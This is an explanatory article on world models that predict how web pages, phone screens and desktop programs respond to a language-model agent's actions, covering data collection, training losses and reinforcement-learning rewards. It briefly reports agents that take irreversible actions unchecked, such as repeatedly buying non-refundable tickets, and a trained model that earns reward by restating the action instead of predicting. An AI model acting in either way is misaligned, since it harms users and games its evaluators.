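# Predicting the next state of a web page or app screen: world models for language-model agents

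## What is being predicted, and why would an agent need it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model operates a website, a phone or a desktop computer on a user's behalf. Here, a world model predicts how the interface will respond to an action before the agent carries it out. For instance, given a shop page and a proposed click on "Add to cart", it might predict that the cart counter will go up by one. Researchers began building such models for the web in late 2024. They use them to help an agent choose between actions and to give it simulated practice.

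### How an agent operates an interface

The agent works in a loop. It receives the user's instruction, an observation (a rendering of what the interface currently shows) and usually a record of earlier steps. The policy, the model that proposes actions, outputs one action. Ordinary software executes it, the interface changes, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent issues a stop action or reaches a step limit. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for desktop computers, sets this limit at 15 steps.

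*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, lets the experimenter choose whether an agent observes a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the page's source code, which the browser parses into a tree of nested elements. It is very long, averaging 1,135 elements and 44,402 tokens (word fragments) per page in one collection of real websites (*Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation*, 2024). An accessibility tree is a structured text listing of the interface's elements, made for screen readers and similar software. It gives each element's role (link, button, heading), its text and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. These trees average about 4,000 tokens in the web data of *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024). A screenshot keeps the layout, colours and pictures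 that both kinds of text lose, but the model must work out which pixels are buttons.

The quality of an accessibility tree depends on how well the site supports accessibility, a limitation that *WEBSERV* (2025) points out, and on how much of the tree the experimenter keeps. For example, *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints a long and a short version of the tree for the same shop-administration page. In the long version, the button "All Store Views" has a property indicating that it opens a menu, which the short version omits. An agent may not need that property to find the right button, but without it, a model predicting the result of the click lacks the best evidence that a menu will open.

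The usual web actions are clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, switching tabs and going to an address. Elements in the tree are numbered, so an agent in WebArena writes "click [1582]" to press the button listed as "[1582] Add to Cart". *VisualWebArena* (2024), a related benchmark with tasks that depend on images, puts such numbers on the screenshot. Desktop agents in OSWorld give pixel coordinates instead, and phone agents tap and swipe.

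### One recorded step

The following example is invented, shop and numbers included. A user has asked an agent to add a blue mug to a cart that already contains two items. The page's accessibility tree, cut to its essentials, reads:

```
[1] link 'Home'
[2] link 'Cart'
[3] status '2 items'
[4] heading 'Blue mug'
[5] button 'Add to cart'
```

The agent's action is `click [5]`. The next tree reads:

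```
[1] link 'Home'
[2] link 'Cart'
[3] status '3 items'
[4] heading 'Blue mug'
[5] button 'Add to cart'
[6] status 'Blue mug is now in your cart'
```

The role "status" marks text that a screen reader should announce when it changes. *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)*, from the web standards body World Wide Web Consortium, gives almost the same example, in which pressing the button adds the text "5 items" near the cart icon. A shop that ignores the guidance might show the new count on screen without exposing it properly in the tree.

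These three pieces make up a transition tuple, written (oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁): the observation at step t, the action taken, and the observation that followed. A world model learned from many such tuples estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next observation, given the current one and the action. For the mug, a good model gives high probability to the second listing and little to one where the counter stays at 2. This is less trivial than it looks. Some shops jump to the cart page after the click, and others first ask for a colour.

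Chae and colleagues add the user's instruction I to the tuple as a fourth item, and their model predicts from oₜ, aₜ and I. The instruction doesn't affect which page follows the click, because the shop's server would respond in the same way whatever the user wanted. But it may help a model that writes a summary pick out the changes relevant to the task.

A tuple also contains no information about actions the agent did not take. The mug tuple, for example, does not include what a click on "Cart" would have shown. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) makes this point about recorded web data in general, which follow a single path through a site.

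### State and observation

The listing does not contain everything that determines what the click will do. For example, the warehouse may have run out of mugs, or the login session may have expired. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part that the agent or model receives.

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for artificial intelligence. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a reward, and two functions that do the work. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The observation function gives the probability of each observation once the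 environment has arrived in a state. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, write the two for web agents as successive random draws:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ), then oₜ₊₁ ~ Z(· | sₜ₊₁).

In the mug example, the click changes records on the server (T), adding an item to the cart and reducing the stock from, say, 14 to 13. The browser then displays the new count and the message but not the stock figure (Z).

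A model that predicts observations from observations has to cover both draws without access to s. If the choice of action reveals nothing further about the hidden state, the best it can do is

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σₛ Σₛ′ P(s | oₜ) · T(s′ | s, aₜ) · Z(oₜ₊₁ | s′),

where P(s | oₜ) is the probability that state s lies behind the page on display. Suppose the mug is out of stock behind one in twenty such pages, and the shop checks only after the click. A perfect model then gives 95 percent to the listing with "3 items" and 5 percent to an out-of-stock message. Further training on the same kind of input cannot shrink the 5 percent, because the page lacks the fact that would settle the matter. The term for two situations that look identical but respond differently to the same action is state aliasing.

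Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot in an office building. If the robot reacts only to its current sensor readings, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. They therefore give it a memory, a probability distribution over states that it updates after each action and observation. Language-model agents use a cruder kind of memory, keeping earlier steps in the prompt, but their world models don't always receive those steps. In *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy conditions on all observations so far, while the world model predicts from only the current page, the action and the instruction. If an earlier page had shown that only one mug was left, that fact would be missing from the world model's input.

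Zhou and colleagues define T as deterministic, as do Ding and colleagues, while Shen and colleagues define it as random. Determinism is a fair description of self-hosted sites that nobody else is using. On a live shop, other customers buy mugs between the observation and the click, so one must either count those customers as part of the state or treat their purchases as chance. The difference hardly matters for the world model, which would be uncertain about the hidden state either way.

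### Why predict instead of trying

An agent could find out what a click does by clicking, but some clicks, unlike adding a mug to a cart, can't be undone. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings as examples from a single shopping site, and Chae and colleagues mention agents that repeatedly buy a non-refundable flight ticket. Shen and colleagues observe that current web agents typically execute an action as soon as they propose it, without separately checking its consequences.

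Trying alternatives is also slow. On VisualWebArena, Gu and colleagues timed an agent that simply acts at each step and another that searches by actually visiting several branches and returning to earlier pages. The first took between 68 and 88 seconds per task, depending on the site, and the second took between 749 and 972. Zhou and colleagues name other obstacles on live sites, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to keep out bots) and unpredictable changes of content. An agent in training meets these delays and obstacles more often because it needs far more attempts than an agent doing one task.

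Then there is the difficulty of starting over. The searching agent got back to an earlier page by resetting the test site and replaying its actions, which Gu and colleagues consider infeasible on real websites. No shop will roll back its database for somebody's experiment. Test environments get round this by running on the researchers' own machines: OSWorld, for example, restores a stored snapshot of a virtual computer. Four benchmarks come up again and again in work on interface world models:

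- WebArena has 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with scripts that restore their starting condition.
- *Mind2Web*, by Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), is a dataset of recorded human action sequences for over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites.
- MiniWoB++, which *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced, consists of small artificial pages with tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes. They average 28 elements.
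- AndroidWorld, from Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps and sets the device's clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each one.

The case for prediction is strongest on live sites, but these are also where controlled measurement is hardest. The case is weakest in environments that an experimenter can reset, because an agent there can try actions without lasting consequences.

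Prediction lets an agent try out an action without side effects. In the formal description given in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), a call to the world model adds a hypothetical outcome to the agent's record without changing the real state, while a call to the environment changes the real state. Prediction requires computation, and the hypothetical outcome may be wrong.

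### Choosing actions and generating experience

Agents use world models in two ways, which have different requirements for predictions. The first is lookahead, which means predicting the results of several candidate actions before executing one. In Chae and colleagues' system, the policy samples candidate actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a value model scores how far each result advances the task. The agent then executes the highest-scoring candidate. WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, works similarly. In the mug example, it would be enough to predict in one sentence that the counter rises to 3 and a confirmation appears. After clicking, the agent receives the real page, so a mistaken prediction may cause a bad choice but does not become the input for the next step.

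The other use is to generate training experience, with the world model standing in for the website. The policy acts on a predicted page, receives another predicted page, and so on, in a sequence called a rollout. Ding and colleagues train their policy on a mix of these rollouts and real expert recordings. The policy needs a whole page to act on, so one sentence about the counter is no longer enough. If the predicted page is missing its "Cart" link, the policy cannot practise checking out. Errors also carry over, because each page is predicted from the one before.

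Environments that run on explicit rules or code can also fill this second role, in place of learned models. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls these environments symbolic, and calls those in which a network generates the responses neural. A programmer, or a language model writing code, can build a small working shop whose counter is always correct. According to the survey, symbolic environments are reliable, while neural ones can generate far more varied situations.

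### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than language models and comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and also learns a model of its surroundings. Around 1990, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, which alternates real steps with hypothetical steps from a learned model. In a small maze, with 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, Dyna generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Unlike web pages, the maze had no hidden state. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built a model that compressed each frame of a video game into a short vector and predicted the next vector from the action, the current vector and a memory of earlier ones. They trained an agent entirely inside the predicted game to dodge fireballs, then moved it to the real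 game. In the Dreamer series, *Dream to Control* (2019) trained behaviour on imagined sequences of compressed states. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trained an agent that collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) trained one to do so from recorded data alone. The first web systems, by Chae and colleagues in October 2024 and Gu and colleagues a month later, applied the same idea but used a language model to make predictions in words. Gu and colleagues argued that language models have already learned much about how websites behave from their training text. Chae and colleagues found general-purpose models poor at predicting the next page, and trained their own on recorded steps.

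## Where do the training transitions come from?

WebArena comes with test tasks but no recordings to train on, so Chae and colleagues had to generate the training steps for their world model. A language model wrote 870 instructions for the benchmark's sites, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, attempted each of them five times. This yielded about 14,200 steps, or a little over three per attempt. They collected no new data for their Mind2Web experiments because that dataset already contains human recordings.

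GPT-4o-mini was a weak agent, completing 9.4 percent of WebArena's own tasks when limited to five actions per task. Its mistakes still produce valid training data, because the record of a click is accurate even when the click takes the agent in the wrong direction. But a weak agent reduces coverage, since one that seldom reaches the checkout page leaves few records of how checkout works.

Chae and colleagues also filtered out repeated pairs of page and action, which would otherwise fill the data with the same few clicks on the home page. On a site with hidden state, this filter discards information about how often each outcome occurs. If the mug's "Add to cart" button worked nineteen times and produced an out-of-stock message once, a model can't learn those odds from a single copy of the pair.

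### Random walks on the open web

Gu and colleagues collected transitions without using instructions to train Dreamer-7B, a world model for their WebDreamer system. They took starting addresses from the October 2024 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program then clicked, hovered, typed and selected options more or less at random. It favoured clicks, because people mostly click, and elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a menu that opens on hovering. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, supplied plausible search queries.

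The program took a screenshot before and after each action. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads images and text, received the two screenshots with a red box around the element in question. It wrote one text identifying the element and another describing what changed. Its instructions were to describe the change in high-level, functional terms and omit trivial details. For the mug, it might write that the item is now in the cart but leave out that the counter went from 2 to 3.

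Gu and colleagues filtered out failed interactions, pages that block automated visitors and potentially harmful content, which left 3,160,247 steps from 1,247,960 web addresses. Clicks make up 84 percent of the steps, hovering 7.6 percent, typing 6.9 percent and selecting 1.5 percent. They also recorded scrolling but dropped it because it contributed little to performance. The average step is the fourth or fifth in its sequence, so the data go beyond landing pages. They collected a further 25,000 steps in the same way for each of the three VisualWebArena sites, leaving out searches whose wording appears in the test tasks.

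A random walk covers many sites but seldom completes a task. Suppose ordering a shirt takes three particular clicks in a row (size, colour, "Add to cart") and each page has 100 clickable elements. A program that picks uniformly among them will hit that sequence once in a million attempts on average.

### Crawling, exploring and carrying out tasks

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines random crawling with two kinds of goal-directed browsing. The web addresses come mainly from FineWeb (about 618,000, in English) and a filtered part of CCI 3.0 (about 64,000, in Chinese), both collections of web text for training language models. Xiao and colleagues chose these sources because a language model has probably already learned something about the sites in them. They also add lists of popular shops, news portals and social networks. The pipeline then has four steps.

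1. **Random crawling.** A program picks executable actions at random from the page's accessibility tree and takes between 3 and 10 steps per site. This produced 293,511 trajectories, that is, recorded sequences of pages and actions.
2. **Self-directed exploration.** Agents built on language models set their own goals and browse for up to 30 steps, which produced 38,356 trajectories. Four different prompts steer them. One asks the agent to guess what a visitor would want and do it, another to combine typing, selecting and clicking, and another to go through the site's main sections. The fourth asks for chains in which later pages depend on earlier choices, such as size, then colour, then cart. It also tells the agent to undo its last choice when a search returns nothing, so that the data include steps back.
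3. **Synthetic tasks.** Starting from Mind2Web's training tasks, a language model proposes things that a user could do on a given site, varies the details and rephrases them. Agents carry out the tasks, and only successful attempts stay in the data. This produced 94,001 trajectories.
4. **Reformatting and mixing.** A program rewrites some of the recorded accessibility trees as HTML, XML, Markdown or the notation of Playwright, a tool for automating browsers. Xiao and colleagues then mix in other kinds of data, including ordinary chat to preserve the model's general abilities.

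The resulting collection has just under 1.06 million items:

| Part of the WebWorld data | Items | Size (GB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random crawling | 293,511 | 22.0 |
| Self-directed exploration | 38,356 | 10.4 |
| Synthetic tasks | 94,001 | 8.2 |
| Existing open datasets of agent recordings | 37,568 | 0.7 |
| Recordings converted to other page formats | 47,855 | 4.0 |
| Chat, question answering, page changes described in words | 547,758 | 5.6 |

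More than half of the items are chat, question answering and descriptions of changes. The advertised total is over a million trajectories, but only about 463,000 are browsing sessions, including the reused recordings. Xiao and colleagues give the shares of the first three parts as 43.3, 20.4 and 16.1 percent. These match the parts' sizes in gigabytes, but by number of items the shares are about 28, 4 and 9 percent.

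The converted pages add less variety than the list of formats suggests. The program parses the accessibility tree and writes the same elements in a different syntax, so the "HTML" lacks whatever the tree lacked. Training on the converted pages teaches the model to answer in several notations but adds no new information about how websites behave.

WebWorld reports the size of its data in trajectories, while Gu and colleagues report theirs for Dreamer-7B in single steps. At 3 to 10 steps each, WebWorld's randomly crawled trajectories contain between 0.9 and 2.9 million steps, which is at most about the size of the Dreamer-7B data.

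### What the filters remove

Xiao and colleagues filter both the addresses and the recordings. Only 15.7 percent of the original addresses led to a reachable site. The researchers use a list of banned words in English and Chinese to remove pornography, gambling and violence. A language model then scores the remaining sites on accessibility, suitable content, interactivity and technical quality, and the researchers discard those that score below the average.

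The recordings are filtered with fixed rules only, to avoid importing the biases of a particular language model. The rules discard trajectories that contain unsafe words or are longer than 30,000 tokens or 30 turns. They also remove every step that leaves the page looking the same, because the page may have failed to load or the network may have been slow.

Some actions really do nothing, however. A shop may grey out "Add to cart" until the customer chooses a colour, and a click on the greyed-out button leaves the page as it was. The rule cannot tell this click from a network failure and removes both. A model trained on what remains estimates

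p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁ ≠ oₜ),

the probability of each next observation given that something changed. For the greyed-out button, that is the wrong quantity. An agent would want to know that the click will achieve nothing, and the training data contain no example of such an outcome. Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld's predictions tend to be too favourable to the agent's action. Filtering out ineffective clicks could contribute to this, although they do not test the connection.

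The third step of the pipeline keeps only successful attempts, which has a similar effect. Failed attempts contain error messages, empty search results and rejected forms, which an agent that looks ahead needs to predict. The random crawls and self-directed exploration don't require success, so they can still supply some of these.

### What another click would have shown

Each trajectory follows a single path, so it leaves out the results of the actions not taken on each page. Going back to try them does not always work. For example, once the mug is in the cart, the browser's back button will not return the counter to 2.

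The missing results matter for lookahead, which compares several actions on the same page. If each page in the training data occurs with only one action, a model can fit the data by learning what usually follows each page while making little use of the action.

On a self-hosted site, an experimenter could collect the missing outcomes by resetting the site, replaying the steps up to the mug page and then clicking something else. Each extra outcome requires another replay. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* instead combines existing trajectories, which often pass through the same pages. It starts with Go-Browse, a collection of trajectories from agents exploring the WebArena sites. The method represents each page by its accessibility tree, then turns the linear trajectories into a graph by merging pages that recur and drawing an arrow for each recorded action.

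With the mug shop, two short recordings are enough for a graph of three nodes:

```
Recording 1:   A --- click 'Add to cart' ---> B
Recording 2:   A --- click 'Cart' ----------> C

Merged:            click 'Add to cart'
               A ------------------------> B
               |
               |   click 'Cart'
               +-------------------------> C

A = mug page, counter at 2
B = mug page, counter at 3
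C = cart page, listing 2 items
```

Page A is now a decision point, meaning that the data contain the results of at least two actions taken from it. It yields two training examples. In the first, the action is "Add to cart", the true next page is B and the alternative is C. In the second, the action is "Cart", the true next page is C and the alternative is B. In general, K actions with K different results allow up to K(K − 1) such examples.

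This procedure extracted 7,730 decision points and 30,920 pairs from 2,839 trajectories, an average of four pairs per decision point. The pairs cover WebArena's shop, content management system, forum, code-hosting site and map. Each pair records that two actions led to different states, without labeling either action as better, and this is what predicted-state matching needs for training.

The graph contains only branches that some agent took. In the example, nobody clicked "Home", so that outcome is still missing. Merging can also combine different states that look the same, a problem called state aliasing. If one visitor has a lamp and a rug in the cart and another has two books, both see "2 items", but clicking "Cart" from the merged node A leads to two different pages.

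### Phones and desktop programs

A crawler can reach millions of websites from a list of addresses. Apps and desktop programs must first be installed, and many require an account, so researchers mostly reuse recordings that others made for training agents. For example, the phone model ViMo draws on existing datasets such as AITW, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Some world models predict the next screen as code, which a browser then displays, but recordings of screens lack the source code that a web page has. Code2World, a phone model of this kind, has a dataset called AndroidCode with over 80,000 pairs of screens and actions, in which the screens have been rewritten as HTML. The training data for gWorld, another such model, is also synthesized automatically. Rewriting makes the recordings usable, but the HTML may not match the original screen, and the world model would then learn the mistake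 along with the transition.

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the desktop transitions for *Computer-Using World Model* from GUI-360, a dataset of agents operating Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They chose successful trajectories without gaps and paired each screenshot with the action taken and the next screenshot. They then removed steps with invalid actions, too much noise or no visible change, which left 2,876 steps for training, 98 for validation and 339 for testing. They gave each pair of screenshots and the action to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, which described what elements changed and what stayed the same.

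The training set is less than a thousandth the size of Gu and colleagues'. It covers three Office programs, which share much of their layout. That may be enough to learn how Office menus and dialogs respond, but it gives little reason to expect good predictions for a photo editor. The set also lacks failed attempts and clicks without effect, the two gaps described above.

Xiao and colleagues took a broader set of desktop steps from AgentNet, another collection of recordings, to test how well WebWorld adapts to other environments. They drew training examples from 17,625 steps on Windows and macOS and set aside 5,000 steps on Ubuntu for testing, so models are tested on a different desktop from the ones they trained on.

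### Mislabelled steps and changing sites

A recorded step can be wrong even when nobody made a mistake. If the second snapshot is taken too early, it shows a half-loaded page, and the rule against unchanged pages does not catch this because the page did change. A rotating advertisement may also change between the two screenshots, and the model that describes the change may describe the new picture as a result of the click.

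A wrong description matters less if the dataset also contains something to check it against. Chae and colleagues first compare the two accessibility trees mechanically to list the added, deleted and updated elements, then ask a language model to put the list into words. Errors in the wording are fairly easy to trace because the description can be checked against the list. Gu and colleagues' descriptions come entirely from one model's comparison of two screenshots, and there are more than three million of them, too many to check by hand.

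Chae and colleagues found that element numbers can change when the browser reloads a page, even if the content is the same. The "Add to cart" button might be [5] on one visit and [12] on the next. A naive comparison of the two trees would report changes that no user could see, and a naive merge would treat the two visits as different pages.

Websites also change after the recording. A shop may move its cart button or add a step to checkout, and the old tuples then no longer match the site. WebArena mostly avoids this by running its sites on the researchers' own machines. But the route search in its map did not work properly, so Chae and colleagues used the live OpenStreetMap site instead.

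### Actions nobody records, and private data

Crawlers on live sites have to avoid irreversible actions, although these are the actions whose results are most useful for an agent to predict. Three of the four prompts for WebWorld's exploring agents forbid payments, and the strictest of these also forbids submitting forms, posting, deleting, registering and logging in. These rules protect the sites and their users, but they leave the data with few account pages, order confirmations and other results of such actions. A self-hosted shop can fill part of this gap because an agent can place any number of orders there, but the resulting data only shows how one imitation shop handles orders, and real shops differ.

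The actions are also unevenly distributed. In WebWorld's data, 77 percent are clicks, 10 percent go directly to a web address and 5 percent fill in a field. Hovering accounts for 0.06 percent, compared with 7.6 percent in Gu and colleagues' data. A model trained on WebWorld therefore gets very few examples of menus that open when the pointer passes over them.

Crawled pages can also contain personal information, such as names in forum posts or contact details on a club's website. Xiao and colleagues' crawler collects only publicly accessible pages and obeys robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a site that automated visitors should avoid. They did not remove personal information from the text, and their agents did not use invented identities when filling in forms. They acknowledge that personal details may remain in the data and advise against using the model without further safeguards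 where privacy is critical. The trained model might also reproduce a real person's details when it predicts the contents of a profile page.

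## How is a language model trained to predict the next state?

A language model generates text one token at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next. To turn it into a world model, researchers put the current page and the action in the prompt and train the model to continue with the page that followed. They start with a model already trained on large amounts of general text, so it doesn't have to learn from the recordings what a shop or a drop-down menu is.

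### The supervised loss

Let hₜ stand for whatever part of the history the prompt includes, up to and including the current observation oₜ. If the next observation consists of the tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | I, hₜ, aₜ) = −Σ Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | I, hₜ, aₜ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's weights, the outer sum runs over the recorded steps and the inner sum over the tokens of each next observation. Chae and colleagues print the logarithm outside the sum over steps, but the next-token objective they describe corresponds to the form given here.

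Training lowers L by raising the probability the model gives to the tokens that came next. For example, after the click on "Add to cart", the cart counter in the next listing reads "3 items". If the model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.5, that token adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss.

Every token counts equally in the loss, and on most pages nearly all tokens are copied from the page before. Suppose the tree has 4,000 tokens and the model copies each with a probability of 0.999. Raising that probability to 0.9995 lowers the total loss by about 2, almost three times as much as becoming certain about the counter. The model can therefore lower its loss a lot while learning little about what the click does. This is one reason Chae and colleagues train on descriptions of changes instead of whole pages.

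### How much history goes into the prompt

In Chae and colleagues' model, hₜ is just the current page. Xiao and colleagues give WebWorld all earlier pages and actions, for up to 30 turns. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its world model only the latest page in full, along with the earlier actions and a short explanation of why the page changed after each one.

History can reveal part of the hidden state, such as how many mugs are left. Fang and colleagues' version would still include an earlier click on "Add to cart" but might have lost the page that showed the number in stock.

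Including the history makes training sequences longer. WebWorld's hold at most 20,000 tokens, enough for five pages of the size that Chae and colleagues measured. WebWorld does better in long interactions than the one-step models that Xiao and colleagues compare it with, but it also trained on about a hundred times as many trajectories, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the history.

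### Transitions first, then reasoning

Xiao and colleagues train WebWorld in two stages, starting from Qwen3 language models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The first stage is one pass through their dataset of 1.06 million items, using the loss given above. For the smallest model, this takes about 7,200 steps and four days on 16 A100 graphics processors.

In stage two, the model learns to reason in writing before it predicts. The recordings don't include this reasoning, so a language model writes it for 1,000 transitions from the same dataset. The reasoning covers the structure of the page, the user's intent and the changes to expect. In the mug example, it might be that element 5 is a button on a product page, that pressing it adds one item, and that the counter should therefore go from 2 to 3. The model trains on these samples for five passes at a lower learning rate, which takes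 two hours on eight processors for the smallest model.

To test the order of the stages, Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning samples alone. The scores are averages of two grades from a judge model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reasoning samples | Without stage one | After stage one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.535 |
| 1,000 | 0.403 | 0.561 |
| 2,000 | 0.430 | 0.537 |
| 10,000 | 0.510 | 0.552 |

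Stage one clearly helps, since 1,000 reasoning samples with it give a better result than 10,000 without it. Using more than 1,000 samples after stage one brings no further gain, and Xiao and colleagues warn that too many can make the model worse. But the differences in the right-hand column are small and follow no steady trend, so they may be partly noise.

The table has no row for zero samples, which would show the score of the stage-one model alone. Without that score, we can't tell how much the written reasoning contributes, if anything. The left-hand column is still rising at 10,000 samples, as expected, since each reasoning sample also contains a transition.

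### What a falling loss leaves open

Xiao and colleagues trained models of six sizes with identical settings and measured their loss on held-out recordings. Larger models reached a lower loss. The final loss followed a power law in the amount of computation, so each doubling of computation reduced it by about the same proportion. They extrapolated the curve to a model with 72 billion parameters, which they had not trained, and saw no sign that the loss would level off.

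This is good evidence that larger models assign higher probabilities to recorded pages. But the evaluation loss has the same weakness as the training loss, since it averages over thousands of copied tokens and a few that depend on the action. It also comes from predictions that start with true pages, so it is weak evidence of how well a model performs in rollouts.

WebWorld's other results are less encouraging. When the model grows from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the judge model's grade for whether the predicted page reflects the action rises only from 70.1 to 71.0 percent, while training time on the same 16 processors increases from four days to almost thirteen.

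### Comparing elements instead of tokens

The token-by-token loss can also penalise predictions that are practically correct. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases in *MobileDreamer*, whose world model predicts a phone screen as a list of elements, each with a label, a text and a bounding box (the rectangle that the element occupies). If the model lists the right elements in a different order, nearly every token is in the wrong place. If it puts a box at [101, 199, 301, 399] instead of [100, 200, 300, 400], all four numbers are wrong, although the boxes overlap almost completely.

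Cao and colleagues therefore add a loss that ignores order. It pairs predicted elements with true ones so that the total cost of the pairs is as low as possible. The cost of pairing a predicted element ê with a true element e is

C(ê, e) = λ₁(1 − IoU) + λ₂(−log p̂(label)) + λ₃(1 − cos).

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 0.98 for the boxes above. The second term depends on the probability the model gives to the true label. The third uses the cosine similarity of the two texts after a separate model turns each into a vector, so texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The λs are weights.

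The matching loss is the average mismatch over all pairs. An element that the model leaves out has no partner, so it adds nothing to this average. This is one reason to keep the ordinary token loss as a second term, as Cao and colleagues do.

The order-invariant loss brings a modest gain. An untrained Qwen3-8B has an F1 score of 0.435 on predicted elements, ordinary supervised training raises this to 0.743, and the order-invariant loss adds another 0.018. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted elements that are right) and recall (the share of true elements that the model found). Most of what the model learns about phone screens evidently comes from the plain token loss, despite its faults.

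### Rewarding the finished prediction

Reinforcement learning is a more general way to avoid relying on the token loss. The model writes a complete prediction, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring predictions more likely. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *RLVR-World*, reasoning that likelihood is only a stand-in for what users of a world model want, such as accuracy.

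They use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as do most of the methods that follow. For each input, the model writes a group of G different answers, which receive the rewards R₁, …, R_G. Each answer then gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

its reward compared with the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. The scoring procedure can be anything that returns a number, because the algorithm needs no gradient from it.

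Wu and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 of the WebArena transitions that Chae and colleagues had collected. Their model writes a list of the elements that change, and the reward is the F1 score of that list. In the mug example, the counter goes to 3 and a confirmation appears. If the model predicts both changes but also predicts a pop-up that doesn't appear, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the reward is 0.8. A predicted change must match the true one exactly, so if the model also gets the wording of the confirmation wrong, the reward drops to 0.4.

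Supervised training raised the F1 score of a small 1.5-billion-parameter model from 11.83 to 49.94 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.11 percent. Precision improved far more than recall, from 48.99 to 72.77 percent, because the model mainly learned to stop predicting changes that don't happen.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with text games shows the same pattern more clearly. Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 38.88 to 73.57 percent on steps where nothing changes, but only from 24.21 to 33.14 percent on steps where something does. The filters of several interface datasets remove the steps where nothing changes.

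### Predicted-state matching

An exact-match reward still ties the model to a fixed format. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* uses no target text. Instead, it uses predicted-state matching, in which a prediction is good if a reader who knows nothing else can use it to pick out the page that actually followed. The training examples are the pairs of outcomes from the merged Go-Browse graph. Each training step works as follows.

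1. The world model, which starts as Qwen3-8B, receives the instruction, the history, the current page and one action. It writes a description of the next state, in any form and at any length up to 2,048 tokens.
2. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, receives this description and two accessibility trees in random order. One is the page that the action led to, and the other is a page that a different action led to from the same starting point. The judge does not receive the instruction, the history, the current page or the action.
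3. The judge chooses a tree. The matching reward is 1 if it picks the true next page and 0 otherwise. A format reward for putting the prediction between the prescribed tags is added with a weight of 0.4:

   R = R_match + 0.4 · R_format.

4. The world model writes eight descriptions for each input, and GRPO updates it from their rewards.

Take the mug-shop pair in which the action is "Add to cart", the true next page is the mug page with the counter at 3, and the alternative is the cart page. The eight descriptions might include these:

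| Description | Judge's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---:|
| "The counter shows 3 items and a message confirms the mug." | Mug page | 1.4 |
| "The cart opens and lists its contents." | Cart page | 0.4 |
| "The page updates to reflect the action." | A guess | 1.4 or 0.4 |

Suppose six of the eight descriptions lead the judge to the right page and all eight keep to the format. The average reward is then 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful description gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Because every description earned the format reward, it doesn't affect these advantages. It affects them only when some descriptions in a group keep to the format and others break it. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing further from the example.

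The reward depends only on the differences between the two pages. A description with the counter at 4 would still lead the judge to choose the mug page, because the alternative is the cart. The method therefore trains the model to predict the kind of result an action has, and tests details only when the two pages differ in them.

A description can also succeed by restating the action. In one published example, the action is a click on a "Files" link, and the trained model predicts that the page will show the repository's files "as the 'Files' link was clicked". That prediction is enough for a judge that does not know the action, but it adds little to the link's label.

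### How well the matched model predicts

The test uses the same task on held-out examples. Guessing would give 50 percent. Gu and colleagues' Dreamer-7B appears here as WebDreamer-7B:

| World model | Correct choices by the judge (%) |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-8B with predicted-state matching | 80.80 |
| WebDreamer-7B | 74.51 |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.17 |
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 62.86 |
| GPT-4o without further training | 49.40 |
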